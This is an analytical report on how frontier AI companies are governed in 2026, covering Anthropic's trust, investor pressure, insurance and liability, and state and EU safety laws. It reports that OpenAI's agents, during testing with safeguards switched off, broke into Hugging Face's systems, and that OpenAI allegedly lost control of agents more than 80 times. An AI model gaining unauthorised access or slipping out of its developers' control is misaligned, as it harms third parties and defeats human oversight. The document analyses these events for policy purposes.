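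The trust influences Anthropic mainly through its choice of directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they could advise against releasing it and replace directors who disagreed. A company can release a model in a day, so the trustees would need to learn of the plan early.

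The trust also has to fill its board seats to hold a majority. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so for at least four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted him even if they had all agreed.

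### Who can overrule the trust?

Before the listing, Anthropic's investors appeared to have the power to abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. Loops found no such power in the company's charter and supposed it was in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October.

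Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The founders already have a majority of the general vote, so outside investors would presumably struggle to remove the trust without the founders' agreement. This protects the trust from shareholders who want faster profits, but it also gives much of the power over the trust to the people it is meant to check. Requiring employees' support is some protection, although OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

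The founders' control should let them refuse a takeover or accept a fall in the share price without losing their jobs. The structure does much less for safety if the founders themselves decide to race. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It normally consults the trust about such changes, but outsiders don't know whether the trustees objected.

Investors can also influence Anthropic without votes. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company in non-voting shares, and five of the seven firms that bought shares privately at the listing already supply it with chips or computing capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner cautions that the existence of such contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press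 Anthropic. The rights still give the company a reason to keep selling new models, and no comparable sum is known to depend on safety.

Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, so it can afford some delay. But about $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fell due in the year after September 2026, and a company has to pay for computers even when they sit idle. Anthropic delayed training in November, eleven days after the listing, so a listed company can still pause briefly. It is much less clear whether one could pause for a year while its rivals continued.

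### Do such guardians defeat their own purpose?

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI and Anthropic have a built-in conflict. Both raise billions of dollars from investors who want a profit, but let self-appointed guardians decide how much of that profit to sacrifice. If the guardians use that power, investors may fight back and leave the mission worse off.

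Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, which led to boycotts and lawsuits. Unilever overrode the board the following year by giving the partner permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried sees OpenAI's crisis as a similar failure, because Altman stayed and several safety-minded directors and researchers left.

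Gioino reports that Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value in the months after the decision, though its shares also fell for other reasons, including its unpopular attempt to buy a large consumer-health business. Fried and Reiter also have only three cases, and foundations have controlled some large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for decades without a similar revolt. But Novo Nordisk's foundation owns more than a quarter of the company, so it gains when the other shareholders do, whereas Anthropic's trustees own no stake in Anthropic.

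Before the listing, Fried preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors could abolish the trust, a threat he expected to keep the trustees from going too far. AI Lab Watch objected to the same power because it might leave the trust unable to do anything shareholders dislike. They disagree mainly about what the trustees are for. If investors can remove the trustees, the trustees can still push the company gently towards safety, which may be enough when safety costs little, but they are of little use when it would cost investors a large part of their money.

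A charter cannot restrain rivals that have not adopted it. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reports a Harvard expert's view that the risk of catastrophe inevitably requires public governance. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, likewise stresses that external regulation remains important when companies use AI.

### What investors have promised

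Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, could in theory act before a company becomes powerful. In November 2023 the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs published responsible AI commitments for such firms, with support from the US Commerce Department. More than 35 firms signed, including General Catalyst and Felicis. They promised to make reasonable efforts to encourage the companies they funded to set up internal oversight, be open about their systems, forecast risks and benefits, test their products and keep improving them.

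Some founders and investors attacked the commitments as a burden on start-ups. But the commitments required little, since a firm could meet them by sending its portfolio companies a guide. Responsible Innovation Labs does not seem to have published any check on what the signers did next. In June 2024 General Catalyst led a €600 million investment in Mistral. Two years later the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F for its safety framework. General Catalyst may have raised safety in private, but if it did, the graders saw no effect.

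Venture capitalists also compete to invest in the best start-ups. If one firm asks for a safety review before it invests, a founder can take money from another that doesn't. The signers therefore face competitive pressure similar to that on developers.

Large funds usually invest later and hold shares in thousands of companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its expectations on AI in 2023. It wants boards to understand and take responsibility for how their companies use AI, to explain how the systems work and to manage the risks. Britain's Legal & General has published similar expectations. Both funds supported a 2024 proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal won 37.5 per cent of the vote, a high share for one that management opposed.

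### Shareholder votes and founders' votes

American shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they pass. Shareholders at four large AI companies voted on the following proposals.

| Company | Date | Request | Support | Founders' voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | December 2023 | Report on the risks of AI misinformation | About 21% | No extra votes |
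| **Amazon** | May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | About 10% | No extra votes |
| **Meta** | May 2024 | Report on the risks of AI misinformation | About 17% | Zuckerberg had about 61% |
| **Alphabet** | June 2024 | Report on the risks of AI misinformation | About 18% | Larry Page and Sergey Brin had about 51% |

The founders' votes make the proposals' support look lower than it was among other shareholders. At Meta, those shareholders controlled only 39 per cent of the votes, so if Zuckerberg voted against the proposal, its 17 per cent overall support means that about 44 per cent of the other votes were in favour. The same calculation gives about 37 per cent at Alphabet. The real figures were probably higher, because some small shareholders did not vote. Meta's outside shareholders were thus about twice as likely as Microsoft's to support nearly the same request, but the Meta proposal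 would have failed even if all of them had voted for it.

These proposals asked for reports and a committee, not for any company to delay a dangerous model. Fund managers can support such requests without costing the company much, but the largest managers rarely do. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock backed about 4 per cent of the environmental and social proposals it voted on, and Vanguard backed none at American companies. Shareholders may also get fewer chances to vote. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped ruling on most company requests to leave proposals off the ballot, which made it easier for companies to exclude them.

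### Have investors changed what companies do?

Investors have sometimes persuaded companies to disclose information. In 2021, after shareholders filed a proposal about Microsoft's surveillance and police contracts, the company agreed to commission an independent review of the contracts' effects on human rights. It is harder to show that investors have prompted disclosures about AI safety. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the shareholder vote on misinformation, but it had already promised the White House such a report in July 2023.

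Amazon's case is a reason not to give shareholders too much credit. In 2019 only about 2 per cent of votes supported a proposal to stop selling its facial-recognition software to governments, and about 28 per cent supported a study of the risks. Amazon stopped selling the software to American police a year later, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, and public anger probably mattered more than the votes.

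There is no published case of investors making a frontier developer delay or withdraw a model. Some pressure may happen in private, but funds have an incentive to publicise their successes, so the lack of a well-known example is some evidence that such successes are rare.

*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) found that responsible investment funds chose companies with less pollution and safer workplaces. But the companies did not significantly improve after the funds invested, and the funds made little use of shareholder proposals. Similarly, a fund that bought shares only in the safest AI developers might not make any developer safer.

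Direct pressure from investors has a better record. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active Ownership*, studied 2,152 attempts by a large investor to change the conduct of 613 American companies. About 18 per cent succeeded, and the successes tended to raise share prices. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2021), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, examined a campaign by New York City's pension funds to let shareholders nominate directors. Companies that the funds targeted for environmental reasons then reduced toxic emissions from their factories. The public could measure those emissions, and the funds threatened the directors' jobs. AI safety has no equally reliable measure, and at several leading AI companies the founders control enough votes to remove that threat.

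Even replacing directors may not be enough. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded larger investors to elect three new directors who it hoped would prepare the oil company for a shift to cleaner energy. Two years later ExxonMobil agreed to buy a large shale-oil producer for about $60 billion, because its board still saw more profit in oil.

The best argument that investors can hold AI companies to safety is that the largest investors own shares in nearly every listed company. Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of each. If a developer gains $100 billion by releasing a model early, but the release causes $150 billion of expected damage to other listed companies, the fund gains $1 billion and loses $1.5 billion. It should therefore want the developer to wait, whereas an investor that owns only the developer would want the release.

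This could give pension funds a reason to demand more caution than a developer's founders would choose. But the fund counts only damage that lowers share prices. If half of the $150 billion fell instead on the health and privacy of people with no shareholder vote, the fund's loss would shrink to $0.75 billion and it would gain from the early release.

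## Can insurance and liability do the work of a regulator?

Investors have little reason to care about harm that does not lower share prices. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, can give a company a reason to prevent such harm, because people who own no shares can sue. Insurance adds a second company, the insurer, that loses money when the first one is careless. Some legal scholars and entrepreneurs hope that liability and insurance together could make AI developers safer without an agency writing detailed rules.

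### How they change a company's choices

Suppose an AI agent that manages hospital appointments has a fault that causes $3 million of expected harm a year, and its developer could fix the fault for $1 million. The developer saves money by doing nothing if the hospitals cannot recover their losses, but if it has to pay for the harm, it saves $2 million in the first year by fixing the fault. Liability creates this incentive even if no official knows about the fault, which is an advantage when developers understand their models better than the government does.

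The effect of liability depends on what a victim has to prove. Under negligence law, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model and most of the evidence is in the company's files. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, so it has a reason to look for precautions a court would not have thought of.

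An insurer can regulate its customers by charging careless ones more, requiring safeguards, inspecting their operations and refusing to cover the worst. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, which began insuring American boilers in 1866, sent engineers to inspect them because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. An AI insurer could similarly charge a developer less if it tests its agents without internet access, and send staff to check that it does. If the law or large customers required insurance, an insurer's refusal to cover a product could keep it off the market.

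Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Insurers usually make the customer bear the first part of any loss, but they still need to see how the customer behaves.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. Now suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of disaster at a cost of $2 billion a year. The safeguard prevents $5 billion of expected harm but saves the developer only $500 million, so a developer that cares only about money will not buy it.

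An insurer has the same problem if its policy has a limit.

| | Most it can lose | Expected loss per year | Saving if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone together** | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| **Developer with $100 billion** | $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| **Insurer with a $500 million policy** | $500 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |

The insurer would lose money by spending more than $5 million a year on preventing this disaster. A policy for the full $1 trillion would fix the incentive, because the safeguard would cut a fair premium from $10 billion to $5 billion. But the developer would not buy that policy voluntarily, because it would be paying $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. Insurers could not provide that much cover either, since the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of combined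 capital in 2024.

The example may be too pessimistic about the most valuable developers. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand, close to the figure in the example. But its shareholders could also lose the value of its future profits. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything each year is an expected annual loss of almost $10 billion. The limit matters more for a smaller developer, for a harm of $10 trillion, or for a company that expects to lose most of its value if a rival overtakes it, since that company has less to lose by taking risks.

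The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes to close the gap with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In the example, the gap is $9 billion a year. A $9 billion penalty for each near miss would close it if near misses happened once a year, but if they happened once a decade, each penalty would have to be $90 billion, which would nearly bankrupt the developer. Thomas objects that legislatures, or courts over years of decisions, would have to define a "near miss" and set the damages while the technology kept changing.

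The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the idea is appealing. The agents reached only five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Compensation for that would probably be small, even though the incident exposed a weakness that could have led to far more damage elsewhere.

### Nuclear and cyber insurance

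Nuclear power is a common example of insurance acting as a regulator. American law requires reactor operators to carry private cover, and the insurers inspect plants and adjust premiums. But Thomas points out that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of $500 million, less than the $750 million to $2 billion of cover on a single commercial aircraft.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments, every nuclear operator must contribute after an accident that costs more than the private policy covers, up to a combined total of about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. Operators therefore do not face the full cost of a severe accident, and the United States relies on federal safety rules and the industry's own inspections to prevent one. Thomas adds that neither insurance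 nor direct regulation prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

Removing the cap would not necessarily help. Japanese law made Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, liable without limit for the 2011 disaster. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. Tepco could not pay that much, so the state took control of the company and financed much of the compensation, which it planned to recover over decades.

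Cyber insurance is a closer parallel for AI. For decades, insurers struggled to make customers more secure because data about attacks was secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. Then a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, made many policies unprofitable. According to the broker Marsh, insurers more than doubled US prices in the year to late 2021. They also began refusing customers that lacked basic protections.

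This worked, but Thomas argues that the reason was how bad security had been to begin with. Companies became safer largely by asking staff for a second proof of identity at login and by installing software updates promptly. Engineers had recommended both for years, so insurers did not have to discover these measures themselves. He concludes that insurance can reduce the worst practices, but a frontier AI regulator would have to identify the best ones.

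Standard cyber controls may not help much with AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's finding that they did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells data to insurers, so it benefits if they believe they need new methods. Still, a second login check would not stop an agent from misusing a system it already has permission to use.

### What AI insurance covers in 2026

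Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude it from policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add ready-made exclusions for generative AI from Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording. Lucas (2026) found in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes.

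Other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, says most insurers are silent on the subject, which could lead to disputes over who pays. Exclusions can cause disputes too. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applicants and a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. The insurer might blame the software and refuse to pay, while the employer blames the manager who made the final decision. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects such disputes over the new exclusions. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers excluded AI broadly, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

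The British market looks somewhat better for buyers. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers there are writing AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering one in 2025 through insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers losses when an AI product performs worse than expected, for example when a chatbot goes from answering 95 per cent of questions correctly to 85 per cent. The insurer can price this risk because it can measure the product's accuracy before the policy starts.

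AIUC, an American start-up, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks a company's controls, and testers attack its agent at least every three months. A company that passes can use the certificate to reassure customers and to get insurance against losses from causes such as leaked data or false answers. This is much closer to regulation than an ordinary insurance policy is, because an agent has to keep passing tests as it changes. But the standard is mainly for businesses that sell or use agents, and it does not govern whether a frontier developer may train its next model.

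Frontier developers have less insurance than their size might suggest. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had bought at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle large claims. Insurers also worry that one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. If thousands of businesses build on the same model, they may all fail together, and an insurer cannot then use premiums from unaffected businesses to pay the claims.

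Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also told investors that more safety testing could affect its competitive position. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

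Such warnings do little to protect the public. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so a company that clearly discloses a danger is safer from shareholder lawsuits, even if it does nothing about the danger. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

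### The lawsuits over safety

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety practices. The state claims that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

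The investigation has already produced information that the voluntary system did not. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An insurer that set its price from the public record would have counted at most a third of them. Bonta's office had the legal power to demand answers and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September.

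The fines are harder to predict. Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI's business and its foundation, for every violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled users. California also wants the profits from the alleged violations and an order to stop the practices. The order might matter most, because it could lead OpenAI to change how it tests its models before anyone else is hurt.

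A non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the private suit over the break-in on 29 September. The suit is not a class action by injured customers; LASST says it had to divert its own staff and resources to respond to the incident. It wants an injunction to keep OpenAI from knowingly gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' computers (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

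The case may depend on whether OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST argues that OpenAI's staff knew what could happen, or deliberately avoided knowing, when they turned off safeguards and gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended. A California law in force since January helps LASST by barring the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. Federal law raises a similar difficulty because the federal hacking statute generally requires intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) examines whether that statute could apply to a company whose agent acted without direct human instruction.

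At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Florida's suit, from June, also names Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence and strict liability, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In September, Florida asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. A judge who agreed would impose a stronger restriction than anything in the White House accord, probably with much less technical help than a specialised agency would have.

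### What a market in insurance would still need

AIUC's founders argue that insurers will keep standards sound because they lose money when the standards fail. This is a good answer to auditors' conflict of interest, since auditors are paid whether or not a model later causes harm. However, an insurer risks only the amount of its policy, and a strict insurer can lose customers to a cheaper rival for years before a rare disaster shows that its strictness was justified.

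Insurers, like licensed private regulators, do better with harms that happen often. If 1,000 businesses use similar AI customer-service agents, an insurer can learn within a year or two which safeguards reduce claims. For a catastrophe that has never happened, it would have to rely on models' test results and on near misses, which developers may prefer to keep secret. A law that made developers report incidents in a common format would help insurers as well as officials. Clear safety rules would also help insurers predict when a court would find a developer negligent.

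Developers with billions in cash can go without insurance, so Congress would have to make it compulsory. Setting the amount would be difficult. Requiring $500 million would have almost no effect on the trillion-dollar risk in the example. Insurers might not sell as much as $50 billion in cover, so requiring that much could amount to a ban on frontier AI unless government provided some of it. If it did, government would need its own inspectors to know what to charge.

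Congress could instead copy the nuclear industry's shared levy. If a dozen frontier developers each had to pay up to $10 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them, they would have a strong reason to watch one another and report a careless rival. The fund would reach $120 billion, more than seven times what nuclear operators would contribute, but it would cover only 12 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss.

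## Does self-regulation delay legislation or prepare for it?

Requiring developers to buy insurance or creating a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) would take an act of Congress. Voluntary arrangements could make such laws less likely, because voters and legislators may stop pushing for them once companies seem to be dealing with the problem. The same arrangements could also make the laws easier to write, because companies that test their models and publish safety policies give legislators something to copy. Both can happen at once if a legislature turns companies' existing practices into legal duties and leaves out whatever the companies resist.

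### How a promise can head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why a company might restrain itself to avoid a law. Campaigning for a law takes money and effort. If a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4, the public would gain 6 by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign with voluntary measures worth slightly more than 6 to the public. If the campaign would cost 9, measures worth slightly more than 1 are enough.

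The public does not lose by accepting such an offer, since it gets slightly more than it would from campaigning for legislation, after subtracting the cost of the campaign. But this assumes that companies keep their promises. AI developers can rewrite theirs, as several did with their pledges to pause, and by then the campaigners may have moved on. Campaigning for laws on frontier AI also looks expensive, because the subject is technical and companies can outspend their critics, so fairly small promises might be enough to prevent legislation.

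The three economists tested part of the theory on American emissions of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of new regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut their emissions more where the threat was greater. This is reasonable evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law, although people in those places may also have put pressure on them as customers or neighbours. It is weaker evidence that the companies' response prevented a law.

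*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three less likely to seek stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The experiments measured opinions about environmental regulation rather than votes on a bill, so they can't show how long the effect would last or whether it would continue after an accident.

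*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six related experiments, which found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax if government could also enrol households in green energy by default. Support recovered when the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve. If the same is true of AI, publishing auditors' findings might stop a weak voluntary scheme from reducing support for a stronger law.

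American voters still seem to want AI regulation, since a large majority supported it in the survey that Thomas cites. Voluntary promises may affect officials more than voters, because officials can present them as action. The September accord describes itself as a stopgap, but Trump favours letting companies regulate themselves.

### What the companies have lobbied for

According to federal disclosures, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to slightly more than OpenAI's. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million. These totals do not show whether a company wanted a stricter or weaker law, so its actual requests are better evidence.

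In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that developers in a voluntary partnership with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. That August it asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. These proposals are the clearest documented example of an AI company trying to forestall legislation by offering voluntary arrangements as a replacement for state law.

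The AI industry then funded political groups on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

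By September 2026 OpenAI's public position had changed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-release evaluations. A few days later OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

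OpenAI may have changed its mind after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also had a commercial reason to want one national law, because three states had by then passed frontier AI laws that the federal bill would override. Either way, the change fits the theory that companies offer more as the threat of regulation grows.

Companies also hire people with government experience. In Britain, Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest. The chair also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in.

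### California and New York turn safety frameworks into duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the best American evidence that self-regulation can prepare for legislation. The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a framework and follow it if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

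The law added several things the frameworks lacked. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, a trivial amount for a company the size of OpenAI.

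SB 53 also kept the frameworks' main weakness, which is that each company writes its own. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and the law did not prevent the change.

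Vague wording causes trouble in law as well. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have penalised the company. Under a voluntary commitment, the dispute would have ended with OpenAI's reply, but under SB 53 a state official could take the company to court.

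SB 53's definition of an incident leaves another gap. It includes a loss of control over a model only if that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack under that part of the law. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely, but OpenAI and the state could argue for months over whether the agents had done so.

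New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended act resembles SB 53. It drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. But it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and it requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

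The history of these laws supports both theories. Legislators copied the published frameworks but left out the harder Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. They also dropped the audits that an earlier draft of SB 53 required. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law to require annual outside audits of large AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*). A voluntary practice can therefore become law in stages if legislators keep returning to it.

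### Europe's code of practice

The European Union passed its law first and worked out the details later. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do this. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups.

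The code's safety chapter adopts the idea of a company framework. Each developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its models and reports the results to the EU's AI Office. Developers that sign the code also must not go ahead with a model whose risks they have found unacceptable, a promise made in Seoul that the American laws left out. The code adds outside evaluations in many cases and deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

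Developers must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta has to show that it complies in another way. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

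Europe relies more heavily on private bodies for other kinds of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act sets general requirements, and two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical details. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards were late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the date when the main requirements take effect from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

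| | Voluntary practice it took over | What it added | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, California** | Published safety frameworks and model reports | Duty to follow the framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **RAISE Act, New York** | The same | 72-hour incident reports and a state oversight office | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
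| **EU code of practice** | Frameworks and the Seoul promise to hold back | Reports to the AI Office, outside evaluations | In use; Commission powers began August 2026 | Fines under the AI Act, restriction or withdrawal of a model |

### Britain waits

Britain has relied on cooperation for longer. The governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it still has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. Companies' willingness to let the AI Security Institute test their models may have made legislation seem less urgent. Ministers had other reasons to wait, including hopes for economic growth. The government also argued, in evidence published by Parliament, that "static forms of regulation" might not suit AI.

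*Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the gaps that cooperation had left. It praises the institute's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. The institute can't require developers to show it a model before release or tell it about an incident. If its assessment of a model differs from the developer's, it can't make the developer act.

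The report lists ten gaps. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The law does not give officials access to models, require independent verification of companies' safety claims, or adequately control how companies train and use models internally. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents afterwards, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open-weight models, better routes to compensation, and more protection for whistleblowers.

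Most of these gaps would remain even if every company kept all its promises. The committee recommends targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. British law would have limited reach because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. It could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but the committee accepts that open-weight models are hard to control once they are released.

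Another parliamentary report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers harms that a frontier safety framework would probably miss, such as discriminatory profiling of prisoners. The committee objects that technology companies can pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though those users are often less able to find the fault. A law based only on developers' frameworks would not solve this problem.

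### Who wrote the rules?

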